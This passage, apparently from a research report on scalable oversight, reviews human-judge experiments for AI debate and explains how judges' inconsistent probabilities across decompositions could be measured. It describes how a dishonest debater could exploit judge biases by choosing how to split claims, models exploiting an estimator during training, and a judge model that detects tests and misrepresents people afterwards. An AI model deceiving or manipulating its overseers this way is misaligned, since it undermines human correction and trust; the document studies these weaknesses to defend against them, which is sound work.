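The experiment did not involve a debate, but an earlier experiment by the same team came closer to one. In that experiment, 192 people answered questions after talking to a language model, and half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. Those who read both arguments were 73% accurate and the rest 69%, while the model alone scored 75%. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the paper, reports that the arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. Judges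 most need help on those questions, but the improvement was too small to give the method an overall advantage.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, also not a debate experiment, in which people who could chat with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody catches the model's mistakes. The pattern did not appear on reading comprehension questions, where participants had too little time to read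 the story and so rarely knew the answer.

No known published test with human judges has shown an oversight method outperforming consultation with a frontier model that chooses its own answer. The more recent experiment by Carro and colleagues did not test this comparison, because its consultants also defended assigned answers.

### Verdicts that change with the presentation

Of these experiments, the one in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* comes closest to testing how far judges' answers move when an argument changes. The researchers used four detective stories with known culprits to generate 68 debates between two accusers. In most of them, they rewrote one side's later speeches to make them longer, add jargon, exploit anchoring (the pull of whatever people hear first) or include fallacies. Verdicts moved towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage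 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

This is relevant to the judges' half of the K-Lipschitz condition, the difference in yes rates between two versions of a question. But it doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the rewriting also changed the content. The longer speeches contained an extra supporting reason, and some of the others contained bad reasoning. The researchers also kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none of them the other way, so ordinary rewording might have less effect.

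Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, each story kept the same speaking order in every version, so this compares two stories with two others, and the second pair may have been harder. Khan and colleagues randomised the positions of the answers and found little position bias among people judging debates.

### What the existing data could still show

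Most of these researchers released their data, and a designer could extract some of the missing quantities before recruiting anyone.

| Study | Assumption the data bear on | What a reanalysis could estimate | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and Christiano | Stability | How far a conclusion moves when the probabilities in their published argument trees shift | The honest trees are incomplete |
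| Khan and colleagues | C5.1 and Claim G | Share of the 47 test questions that most judges got wrong | About 20 verdicts per question, spread over several conditions |
| Rahman and colleagues | Claim G and shared errors | Whether judges with the same beliefs go wrong on the same claims | Fewer than four debates per claim on average |
| Carro and colleagues | C5.1 and shared errors | Whether voting helps as much as independent errors would predict | One debate per participant |
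| Recchia and colleagues | C5.1 and Claim G | Share of the 48 questions that most participants got wrong after research | No debates |
| *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* | K-Lipschitz condition, on the judges' side | Differences in verdicts between versions of the same debate | About five participants per rewritten debate |

The data from Recchia and colleagues are the best suited to testing Claim G, though they do not come from debates. About 100 people answered each question, enough to distinguish questions that misled most of them from questions that divided them. The model got 12 of the 48 questions wrong, and an analyst could check whether most people accepted its answers on those 12.

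Stability is harder to recover from these experiments. Judges gave a verdict, and often a confidence rating, on the question as a whole. Without their probabilities for the subclaims, we can't calculate how much a small change in one subclaim would have moved the conclusion. Retest noise also can't be measured in the Khan data, where judges saw each story only once, or in the two datasets with one debate per participant.

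### How high the standard should be

In a 2025 forum discussion of prover-estimator debate, Barnes argued for experiments with better-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate. She wants researchers to test whether the method reaches the right answer with very high reliability. If they instead aim for a statistically significant gain over a baseline, they need many trials, so each trial has to be cheap and the debates become shallow.

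Irving agreed and said that this high standard had set Barnes's experiments apart from some of the later ones. He complained that the later experiments were too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, and that the weak results led to too little empirical work on the details. He hoped for more experiments with human participants and for sets of questions designed to bring out obfuscated arguments.

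How good the published results look depends on the standard used. Khan and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues both found that debate produced significant gains over consultancy. But the judges' error rates of 12% and 30% are far from very high reliability, even though the judges in the Khan study were trained and worked for weeks.

More participants would not be enough to fix the problem Irving describes, because even an experiment with thousands of judges would miss obfuscation if its questions did not allow for obfuscated arguments. Such an argument has to be too large for the honest debater to search. In the Khan study, each debater had at most 450 words to argue about a short story that both could read in full, so an honest debater could usually look for the passage that settled the question.

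Barnes's approach also has a limitation, because a few dozen careful debates are not enough to distinguish a method that is right 99% of the time from one that is right 95% of the time.

### Prover-estimator debate without people

None of these human experiments used prover-estimator debate. Guan and Hou (2026) describe *When Debate Fails* as the first complete empirical test of the protocol, but it had no human participants. They trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model, one as prover and one as estimator, on questions from QuALITY. The training did not produce truthful reasoning, and the models either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way such models learn, and they argue that the model's small size does not fully explain the failure. Results from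 such a small model are weak evidence about frontier systems.

To reflect the stability requirement, Guan and Hou had the oracle, a language model, check each leaf question several times and took a majority vote. Repeated checks make the answers less noisy but can't make a decomposition stable. Guan and Hou justified using a model as the oracle by assuming that anyone with basic reading skills could easily answer the questions, so they took the accuracy of human judges for granted.

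## Choosing questions, reference answers and judges

Guan and Hou could assume their judges were accurate because their questions needed only basic reading skills. The safety case sketch, however, concerns AI research tasks that would each take a person 5 to 15 days, and Buhl and colleagues require good human input "over the relevant distribution of human-judged queries". A designer therefore has to find out which questions the judges will face before deciding how to score the answers and whom to recruit.

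### Questions from ordinary work and questions from debaters

An experimenter can draw test questions from the natural distribution (questions people ordinarily answer) or from the induced distribution (questions trained debaters send to the judge). Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, calls the two "super different". Trained debaters may concentrate on strange questions that people rarely encounter, and most of those could be among the small fraction that people get wrong.

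If the retry code that programmers misread makes up 1% of their ordinary work, a study of 300 ordinary questions would include only about three on such code (these numbers are illustrative). Its measured error rate would be about 1%, even if debaters asked about that code in half of their debates.

The choice of distribution also affects whether an error-tolerant protocol can establish anything. In Irving's version, Bob may rewrite the judge's answers to a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of the distribution μ. Alice can win only if her argument still holds after these changes. Wei Dai, commenting on the post, offered a pessimistic analogy in which the judge is an oracle that knows whether any given computer program will eventually stop, and μ is spread evenly over all programs. The answers relevant to one program are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can rewrite all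 of them, and the oracle is no help to Alice. Bob might also be able to rewrite all the relevant answers from a human judge if μ is the natural distribution and debaters ask unusual questions.

To sample the induced distribution, experimenters run trained debaters on the kind of task the system will face and save the leaf question from each debate, word for word, with everything the judge would see. They should also save the chain of subclaims above it. Buhl and colleagues warn that a debater could define a term differently in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only the leaf might not notice. Experimenters should then draw the test questions at random from the saved set and keep the confusing ones, because removing them would change the distribution being sampled.

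Such a sample goes out of date because, in the safety case sketch, training continues throughout deployment and the debaters keep changing. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell also point out that the debaters that matter are the ones that learn to help or exploit the particular judge they face. A designer should therefore collect new leaf questions after each substantial round of training and whenever the type of judge changes. Including some questions from the previous round helps to show why judges are doing worse. If they do worse only on the new questions, the debaters may have found a weakness, but if they do worse on both, the judges themselves have probably changed.

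Many designers will have no trained debaters and must instruct existing models to argue each side. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, note that such experiments assume current models can imitate honest and dishonest behaviour reasonably well. Carro and colleagues required their debaters to keep to a consistent line of argument, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position in different words. Human debaters have a similar limitation, since subject experts may have no practice at telling a misleading but coherent story. Leaf questions from these substitute debaters are good enough for finding faults in a study's design, but judges' error rate on them may be lower than it would be with debaters trained to win.

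A designer can also add questions chosen for their difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute's agenda *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* calls for a dataset of debate questions on which a dishonest system could succeed with obfuscated arguments. The designer should report results on such questions separately, because the questions come from neither distribution.

### What to score the verdicts against

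In mathematics and programming, experimenters can often find the right answer without relying on anyone's opinion. For example, they can run the payment program and see whether it records the identification number before it contacts the card network. Such questions take few resources, so a study can include enough of them to detect systematic error. Irving and Askell recommend starting in fields like these, with questions that have plausible wrong answers and a right answer that the experimenters know but the judge doesn't.

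The drawback is that good results in a verifiable field may not carry over (doubt D6.2). *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes the same problem in training AI systems. Developers can train a system on tasks that are easier to supervise, but they then have to predict its behavior on harder tasks, which they can't evaluate directly. Testing the same judges in several verifiable fields would partly check whether results carry over. If the judges make very different errors in code and in statistics, neither result is much of a guide to how they would judge research advice. Similar errors in both would be weak evidence that the results carry over.

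Experimenters can also ask easy questions about a text and hide the text from the judge, as Khan and colleagues did. UK AISI suggests restricting what the judge can see as a stand-in for human limitations. Sudhir and colleagues describe other ways to give debaters an advantage, such as using stronger models or, in their own experiment, giving only the debaters a calculator. Reference answers based on a hidden text are dependable because anyone can check them by reading it. But judges who can't see the text lack only information and would understand it if they saw it, whereas a person who can't follow a proof gains little from seeing it. Hidden-text questions are therefore a good test of whether judges can spot selective quotation. They are a weaker test of judges at leaf questions, who have all the relevant material but may still misread it.

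Arguments with known flaws allow a more detailed test. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, coding, law and Lojban, in which experts marked the errors. Language models made some of the errors on questions chosen because models got them wrong, and inserted others on request. Experts reviewed the inserted errors and sometimes rewrote them. For one set of science questions, experts wrote the flawed solutions themselves.

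Annotated errors let an experimenter ask judges what is wrong with an argument as well as whether they accept it. One of the coding tests in *FindTheFlaws* consists of arguments with the right conclusion about whether a program works but the wrong account of its errors. A study that recorded only verdicts would mark a judge who accepted one of these arguments as correct. In debate training, the same judge would reward debaters for false criticism that supported the right side.

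Planted flaws can't show how judges would cope with errors that nobody has thought of, and trained debaters have an incentive to look for such errors. The questions also need checking. Experts found the questions unambiguous and ready to use for only 120 of the 192 Lojban solutions and 222 of the 319 medical solutions. If the rest had stayed in, a study could have mistaken ambiguity in the questions for judge error.

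For questions that no program can check, the remaining source of reference answers is a panel of experts, which is slow. In her talk *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers of Google DeepMind describes an example in which ordinary raters check facts with the help of an AI assistant and expert fact-checkers provide the reference answers. Her team chose fact-checking partly because its right answers are arguably more objective than judgments of quality. Expert panels could also assess research advice, for which UK AISI wants a benchmark.

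Experts can agree and still be wrong. An experimenter can estimate how often this happens by including some verifiable questions among those given to the panel, without saying which they are. Experts may also fail to agree. Recchia and colleagues excluded sentences from their legal, surgical and Lojban solutions if no majority of experts called them either correct or flawed. This makes the reference answers more reliable, but it probably removes questions on which ordinary judges would do badly. Debaters can still send such questions to the judge, so a study should report how many it left out.

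Experimenters who don't know the right answer to a question sometimes know that a particular detail shouldn't affect it. Irving and Askell mention a study in which researchers sent employers otherwise identical résumés under names that sounded white or African American. Nobody knows whether a particular applicant deserved a call, but most people would agree that the name shouldn't matter. If changing the name changes the verdict, one of the two verdicts is wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

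### When nobody knows the right answer

Dai also objected that experiments can't verify ε, the fraction of questions people get wrong, where no correct answers are known.

Irving's first reply was to compare the judges with teams that have more expertise and time. An experimenter could draw 200 leaf questions and give a team of specialists a week on each one, while an ordinary judge would have ten minutes (these numbers and those in the next paragraph are illustrative). If the teams contradict the judges' majority on 12 questions, the estimate of ε is 6%. The estimate will be too low if the specialists share the judges' blind spots, and mistakes that only the specialists make will raise it. The experimenter could test the specialists by recording their answers after an hour, a day and a week. If the answers are still changing at the end, a week was probably too short.

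His second reply was to base ε on competitiveness instead of safety, setting it just below the level at which the system stops making progress. If progress stops at 4%, ε might be 3%. This is most useful when combined with the expensive sample. In this example, the arguments can tolerate errors on 3% of questions but the judges seem to be wrong on 6%, so the designer needs better judges, more redundant arguments or a narrower task.

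The main advantage of consistency and rewording tests is that they need no reference answers, so they avoid Dai's objection. If a judge gives different answers to two wordings of a yes-or-no question that mean the same thing, one of the answers must be wrong. So if judges contradict themselves on, say, 10% of such pairs, at least 5% of their answers are wrong, even if nobody knows which. These tests can't set an upper limit on the error rate, because a programmer who misreads every version of a piece of retry code in the same way will never contradict himself and will get a perfect score.

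### Choosing the judges

Buhl and colleagues allow the human judgment behind the simulated judge to be an average or a sample of several people's judgments. The designer has to decide which kind of judgment to use before recruiting, because a panel's majority can have a quite different error rate from a typical member.

Crowd workers are the cheapest option. Carro and colleagues recruited people whose first language was English and who had a 95% approval rate on Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Recchia and colleagues required a 97% approval rate for the experiment in which people talked to a language model before answering. They chose questions that would be hard without specialist knowledge, so that people could rely less on what they already knew.

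This makes sense for a whole debate, but a judge is supposed to be able to answer a leaf question. Someone who has never programmed will struggle with twenty lines of payment code, and the result won't show whether programmers misread it. Crowd workers are better suited to leaf questions in ordinary language and to early trials of the procedure.

Domain experts are less likely to fail through ignorance, but Irving and Askell caution that knowing a subject may be quite different from judging arguments about it. They cite evidence that experts in politics may forecast worse than non-experts. They also describe an informal debate about theoretical computer science in which a layperson chose the lying debater because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest debater never noticed. In the next debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout. Where the protocol doesn't allow questions,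 experimenters can have each judge restate the claim before ruling on it.

Training might improve judges, as it has improved forecasters, whose results were still better one to two years after brief training in probability. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project also found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and stayed accurate for years. Irving and Askell hope researchers can find or train "superjudges" in the same way, ideally with a selection method that doesn't depend on knowing the right answers. But researchers need the right answers at least once to show that the method works. The final test should also use new questions, because some people will have passed the selection by luck.

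If the judges form a panel, each should record a verdict before any discussion. By Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority vote of independent judges is more accurate than a single judge if each is better than chance, and less accurate if each is worse. Discussion can make the judgments less independent without improving them. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and the discussion did not help. The researchers had recorded verdicts before the discussion, so they could also calculate how accurate a simple vote would have been.

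In its cognitive science agenda, the UK AI Security Institute asks whether extra time for reflection is worth the loss in training data, and says that people should ideally decide quickly on both very easy and very hard questions. A designer could set a time limit that would be practical for training and give some randomly chosen judges much longer. Errors that disappear with the extra time are probably due to haste, and those that remain are more likely to come from a misunderstanding or a bias. Roger Dearnaley similarly says, in a comment on Irving's post, that some causes of human error produce mostly random mistakes while others, such as manipulation, can produce predictable ones.

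Less is known about the effects of pay. Researchers had rarely studied how paying for good answers affects this kind of task, so Recchia and colleagues included it as a secondary question in their experiment. Designers who want to offer bonuses could likewise assign them at random.

The proportion of false claims matters too. The Institute warns that people auditing AI systems may find it hard to stay attentive when nearly everything they see is fine. If most claims in training are true, a test in which half are false could therefore make judges look more vigilant than they would be in training.

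### Models that stand in for the judges

Training requires far more verdicts than people can supply, so a model trained to imitate the human judges will usually replace them. Even an excellent study of human judges does not settle claim C5.2 of the safety case sketch, which limits how much the model's answers may differ systematically from theirs.

Carro and colleagues' results show that models can differ greatly from people. They ran similar debates with people and with language models, some of which were told to hold true or false beliefs about the topic. Debate improved people's accuracy overall. Among the models told to hold false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. An experimenter who replaced people with one of these models would therefore have reached a different conclusion about debate depending on the model.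 Both models were following instructions and had no special training to reproduce human verdicts. A model trained to do so might do better, but this would have to be shown.

Panels of models are also poor substitutes for panels of people. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of jurors based on the same Qwen3 model, and 0.66 to 0.71 for those based on MiniMax models. Mixing model families under a shared prompt did not make the errors independent. By the standard formula for correlated votes, nine jurors whose errors have a correlation of 0.95 provide about as much information as 1.05 independent jurors. A designer therefore can't use a simulated panel to estimate how much a human panel would gain from extra members.

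To test C5.2, an experimenter needs new leaf questions and people whose answers the model has never seen. Suppose 40 people answer each question. The experimenter splits them at random into two groups of 20 and compares the groups' yes rates, which shows how much the rates vary by chance. If the model's probabilities differ from one group's rates by more than the other group's rates do, the model differs from people by more than chance.

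A model could be right as often as people while making different mistakes, so comparing overall accuracy isn't enough. The forum post *Can we trust the judge?* proposes modelling human judgment with signal detection theory, which measures how well a judge tells true claims from false ones separately from how readily the judge says yes. The model should match people on both. The most dangerous differences occur when the model accepts false claims that people would reject, since training will reward debaters for finding such claims. As debaters find more of them, the model may agree with people less often on leaf questions even if it hasn't changed, so this test needs repeating whenever the questions are refreshed.

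A model that detected the test could imitate people faithfully during it and misrepresent them afterwards. Buhl and colleagues would address this by testing whether the judge model is capable of such deception. They leave open whether this approach would work for a sufficiently capable model.

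## Testing whether verdicts agree across decompositions

An experimenter can test judges' consistency by asking them about a whole claim and about its parts, then checking whether both sets of answers lead to the same conclusion. This matters for debate because if two honest ways of splitting a claim lead to different conclusions, at least one conclusion is wrong, and a debater who controls the split can pick the conclusion that suits them.

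### How a debater could exploit inconsistent judges

In earlier recursive debates, the opponent chose which subclaim to challenge. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), the prover both writes the subclaims and picks which one the debate pursues.

A commenter on the forum post about the protocol asked what would happen if people always rated claims with negative sentiment as improbable. Bob, the estimator, might defend himself by predicting and repeating the judges' probabilities, but these need not be consistent with one another. The commenter suspected that Alice could steer the debate to a point where the judges' probabilities conflict, and then fault Bob for either disagreeing with the judges or contradicting himself.

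Suppose Alice claims that a long argument contains an error, and splits the claim into four according to where the first error is (all numbers are illustrative). Judges give a 26% chance to an error somewhere in the argument, but 14% to each of the four locations. If Bob also gives each location 14%, his estimates add up to a 56% chance of an error overall, more than twice the judges' 26%. If he gives each location 6.5% so that the total is 26%, Alice can object that 6.5% is too low for any location she picks, and the judges will agree with her.

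The theorems allow verdicts to differ across decompositions, because each verifier machine defines its own right answer, and a judge asked about the whole argument is a different machine from the same judge asked about its four parts.

Irving called this a big issue and said he would try to get more work done on it. He thought it might be possible to find protocols that withstand some kinds of systematic error.

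### Support theory

Psychologists have studied this kind of inconsistency since the 1970s. The best-known account is the one Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994), according to which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description A has a support value s(A), the strength of the evidence that the person finds for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than the alternative B is

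P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose a programmer gives the evidence that a bug is in the payment module a strength of 2, and the evidence that it is elsewhere a strength of 8 (illustrative values). Her probability that the bug is in the payment module is then 2/10, or 20%. If the question names the currency, refund and retry code, she may think of more evidence for the payment module, and a rise from 2 to 3 would bring her answer to 3/11, or 27%. If the question instead lists places outside the payment module, and the evidence for those rises from 8 to 12, her answer falls to 2/14, or 14%. A debater can use this unpacking effect by being specific about the possibilities that help their case and vague about the others.

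The theory assumes that when H consists of two exclusive parts, H₁ and H₂,

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂)

The first inequality means that naming the parts tends to increase support. The second means that judging the parts separately and adding the results tends to increase it further. Tversky and Koehler originally treated the last two quantities as equal, but in 1997 Rottenstreich and Tversky allowed the sum to be larger. Psychologists call judgments subadditive when the separately judged parts add up to more than the whole.

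*The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997) describes an experiment with 115 Stanford students and staff. Participants learned that a student had taken a particular course and was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. They estimated the probability of each major separately. The four probabilities should total 100%, but only 7 of the 115 participants gave totals of 100% or less.

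The researchers attribute the excess to people grouping the alternatives together. Someone judging whether a student majors in economics compares economics with "not economics" and doesn't fully consider the three majors this includes. If the evidence favours all four majors equally, but people give each major's alternatives half the support they would get separately, they assign each major a probability of 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%, and the four probabilities add up to 160%.

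The totals were also higher when the evidence was a course typical of social science students, such as statistics, than when it was a course such as modern physics. Koehler and colleagues call this the enhancement effect. In a debate over code, comparable evidence might be that a file was written in a hurry. That fact supports every kind of bug, so it could raise all the judged probabilities and therefore their total.

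Expertise doesn't remove the problem. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein reported in 1978 that people who saw an incomplete diagram of reasons why a car might not start, including car mechanics, gave too little probability to "all other problems". In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues found that physicians given brief clinical cases also discounted possibilities the question didn't specify. In *Forecasting Trial Outcomes* (2002), Fox and Birke found in six studies using tort, custody and antitrust cases that lawyers gave higher probabilities to outcomes described in more detail.

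However, Sloman and colleagues showed in 2004 that unpacking a category into unusual examples can lower its judged probability. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, suggest that people judge probability by bringing examples to mind. A question about "a tax, corporate, patent, or other type of lawyer" makes lawyers easier to think of. A list of rare types makes people look for examples that are hard to think of, so they conclude that the category is small. A dishonest debater could therefore list unlikely errors to make error in general seem unlikely.

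People also make the cruder mistake of judging "A or B" less likely than A, which is impossible because anything that makes A true also makes "A or B" true. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people do this very often, and not because they take "or" to exclude both being true. They seemed to be averaging the two likelihoods. A judge who does this might think an error in the retry code is more likely than an error in the retry or refund code.

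### Random noise as an explanation

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that people follow the rules of probability but have noisy memories. In their model, a person estimates how often something happens by going through remembered episodes and counting those in which it happened. The person misreads each episode with a small probability d. If the true probability is P, the average estimate is

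P + d − 2dP

If d = 0.1 and an event occurred in 20 of 100 episodes, the person on average misses 2 of the 20 and wrongly counts 8 of the other 80, and so counts 18 + 8 = 26. If the event consists of four exclusive parts that occurred 5 times each, the person counts an average of 14 for each part, or 56 in total. These are the judges' figures in Alice's debate. In general, the estimates for n exclusive parts add up to (n − 1)d more than the estimate for the whole, here 3 × 0.1, or 30 percentage points.

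This matters for the safety case sketch, which predicts that random mistakes will cancel out over training. In this model, random misreadings produce a systematic error, because a rare event offers many more chances to count an episode wrongly than to miss one. A thousand judges would still average 14% for an event with a probability of 5%. Slips in yes-or-no answers have the same effect. If judges press the wrong button 10% of the time, a claim that none of them believes gets a yes rate of 10%.

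The model also predicts that the noise will cancel in certain combinations of judgments. For any events A and B, probability theory requires

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Two terms have a plus sign and two have a minus sign, so the d's cancel. Suppose A is an error in the retry code and B is a rounding error, and the true probabilities are 0.2 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.1 for both and 0.4 for at least one. With d = 0.1, people's average judgments are 0.26, 0.34, 0.18 and 0.42, and the combination is still zero.

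In other combinations some noise is left over. Probability theory also requires

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

but this has one more plus than minus, so average judgments should give d instead of zero. In the example, the judged values are 0.26, 0.26 and 0.42, which leave 0.10. An experimenter can therefore measure the noise without knowing any of the true probabilities.

Costello and Watts tested these predictions with questions about the weather in Ireland, such as the chance that a random day is cloudy and cold. In their first dataset, 83 people judged 12 pairs of events. About half the time, they rated "A and B" as more likely than one of the two events alone, which can't be true. Yet the combination of judgments in which noise should cancel averaged 0.66 points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, with 66 people and nine pairs, four combinations that should each equal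 d averaged between 22.5 and 26.5 points, and two that should each equal 2d averaged 48.7 and 52.7.

The agreement is impressive, but one result is weaker than it looks. The second experiment included two combinations in which noise should cancel, and Costello and Watts report that together they averaged −0.01. Separately, one averaged −3.90 and the other 3.82. Both are more than three standard errors from zero if we treat the 594 values behind each average as independent, though they aren't fully independent because each person supplied nine of them. The near-zero overall average therefore comes from two deviations that happen to offset each other. According to Zhu and colleagues, later work confirmed that individual pairs of events deviate from zero in predictable ways, and the revised model attributes this to extra noise in judgments about "and" and "or".

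Zhu and colleagues derive the same average judgments without any misreading. In their model, a person brings N examples to mind. Because a few examples are a poor guide, the person hedges by adding β imaginary examples on each side. If S of the N examples fit the description, the estimate is (S + β)/(N + 2β). On average this equals Costello and Watts's formula, with

d = β / (N + 2β)

With β = 1, eight examples give d = 0.1 and two examples give d = 0.25, which is about the level in the weather experiment. The hedging makes each judgment more accurate on average but also makes judgments inconsistent with one another. Judges could therefore do well on single leaf questions even if someone who chooses how to split claims could still exploit them.

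The two models make different predictions about conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost on an icy day. Zhu and colleagues' model predicted average judgments better in their two experiments. The stability condition in prover-estimator debate also concerns conditional probabilities.

### Telling the explanations apart

A designer needs to know which explanation fits the judges, because each implies different things that make the inconsistency worse and different ways to reduce it.

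| Comparison | Support theory | Misread memories, constant d | Few mental examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of n separately judged parts, minus the whole | Positive; depends on the evidence | (n − 1)d, whatever the parts are | Same, with d depending on the number of examples |
| One question naming the whole, against one question listing its parts | Listing usually raises the answer | No change, or a shift towards 50% if lists add noise | Common examples raise it, rare ones lower it |
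| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | No particular value | Zero | Zero |
| More time to think | No specific prediction | No change | Smaller gap, if people use the time to think of more examples |

Existing results count against the simplest noise account, in which d is constant. If it were, the four judged probabilities in the Stanford experiment should total 1 + 2d whichever course the student took, but the totals differed between courses. A defender could reply that more confusing evidence raises d. In that case, a debater can raise d by choosing the evidence, and a designer can't measure d once and assume that it will stay the same.

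Support theory has difficulties too, since its first inequality does not allow lists to lower a judgment. Like both noise models, it also implies that the probabilities of a claim and its opposite add up to 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals above 100% in some cases and below it in others in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. A study of judges should therefore include the simplest split, asking some people whether an argument contains an error and others whether it is free of errors.

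It is also unclear how large these effects would be for leaf questions. People who estimate how often Irish days are cloudy have to rely on memory, whereas a judge with twenty lines of code can reread them, which might make d much smaller than 0.25. The physicians and lawyers worked from written case descriptions and were still inconsistent, but they were making predictions, and rereading the descriptions would not have given them the answer.

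### Building the test

Judges must be able to answer the whole claim directly, because the test compares that answer with their verdicts on the parts. This rules out most claims in the payment argument, where an experimenter could test only those one or two levels above the leaves. Saved chains of subclaims from debates between trained debaters are a good source of claims to test, because they show how the debaters split claims in practice.

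The events whose probabilities are added also have to be mutually exclusive. An argument can have errors in several parts, so even a consistent judge's probabilities of an error in each part can add up to more than the probability that the argument has an error at all. If each of eight parts independently has a 5% chance of an error, the total is 40%, but the chance of at least one error is only 34%. Asking for the probability that each part contains the first error solves this, because only one part can contain it.

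The experimenter then prepares several versions of each item:

- a question about the whole argument
- separate questions about 2, 4 and 8 parts, with the eight fitting inside the four and the four inside the two
- a single question that lists the parts, once with likely errors and once with unlikely ones
- separate questions from a different split, for example by type of error instead of location

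Every judge should see the complete argument whichever question they answer, so that only the question differs. In a real debate the judge may see only the disputed part, and the experimenter can test that as a separate condition.

The experimenter also needs to control for time. If one judge has ten minutes for the whole argument and four judges have ten minutes each for a quarter of it, the split argument gets four times as much attention. The four judges may then find errors that the first judge missed, in which case splitting the claim will have improved the answer. The experimenter can check whether the extra time explains the improvement by giving some judges forty minutes for the whole argument.

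A gap between judges' answers about the parts and about the whole shows that an answer is wrong, but not which one. Testing judges on arguments with known errors, and on matching arguments known to be sound, can help identify it. If splitting arguments raises the total for flawed ones but not for sound ones, it is helping judges find errors. If it raises both totals by the same amount, as the noise models predict, it is adding bias.

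The same judge can answer all the versions, or different judges can answer one version each. Using the same judges takes fewer people and shows which of them are inconsistent, but they may notice that the questions are related and make their answers consistent. Koehler and colleagues reduced this risk by mixing up the order of their 16 questions and giving the student a different first name for each major. Using different judges is closer to training, where a judge rules on one leaf question without seeing the others. It can still reveal inconsistency if the experimenter assigns people to questions at random, because if each person's probabilities add up correctly, the group means will too, apart from chance, though the medians may not.

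The basic discrepancy score for a split into n exclusive parts is

D_n = (sum of the mean probabilities for the parts) − (mean probability for the whole)

For other decompositions, the experimenter applies the combining rule to the judged probabilities of the subclaims, then subtracts the judged probability of the whole claim. The difference is the item's score. The experimenter should keep each item's score separate, because scores of +0.3 and −0.3 average to zero even though a debater could exploit both items.

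Some protocols use yes-or-no verdicts, which can disagree across splits even when the judge's probabilities are consistent. A judge who thinks there is an 80% chance of an error, spread evenly over four parts, will say yes when asked whether there is an error anywhere and no when asked about each part. If the protocol counts an error only when some part gets a yes, the final verdict will then be that there is no error. Training the judge in probability would not fix this. The experimenter should therefore also record how often different splits lead to different final verdicts, and compare that with the rate implied by the judges' stated probabilities.

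### A worked case

Suppose an eight-step argument has a 20% chance of containing an error, and the first error is equally likely to be at any step. The judges follow the noise model with d = 0.1. All the numbers below are illustrative.

| Number of parts | True probability of each | Average judged probability of each | Total | Discrepancy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the whole) | 0.200 | 0.26 | 0.26 | – |
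| 2 | 0.100 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.025 | 0.12 | 0.96 | 0.70 |

A debater who wants the argument rejected should split it into eight parts, which makes an error look almost certain, while one who wants it accepted should leave it whole. If the debate rejects any argument with more than a 50% chance of an error, it accepts this one when it is split into two parts and rejects it when it is split into four. Each individual judgment is off by less than ten percentage points, so none of them looks alarming.

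If the experimenter asks 100 different people each question, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.25, the score for four parts has a standard error of 0.25 × √5/10, or about 0.056. A true discrepancy of 0.30 would be easy to detect. The score of 0.10 for two parts has a standard error of about 0.043, so 100 people per question would be barely enough to detect it. The full set of 15 questions requires 1,500 answers per argument, but one person can answer a question about each of many different arguments.

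The noise model adds 0.10 to the score for every extra part. If the scores were 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25, each extra part would add less than the one before, so a constant d would not fit. The experimenter would then check whether the discrepancy was larger for arguments with suspicious features throughout, as the enhancement effect suggests.

How small d must be depends on the combining rule. When a subclaim is almost certainly true or false, the noise shifts its probability by nearly d, so judges can stay within the ε = 0.05 of the earlier stability example only if d is at most about 0.05. With d = 0.1, each of the eleven true subclaims in that example gets a probability of about 0.90. If we treat them as independent, the conclusion's probability falls to 31% when all eleven must hold, but under the majority rule it is still about 97% even at d = 0.25.

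### Whether training or correction helps

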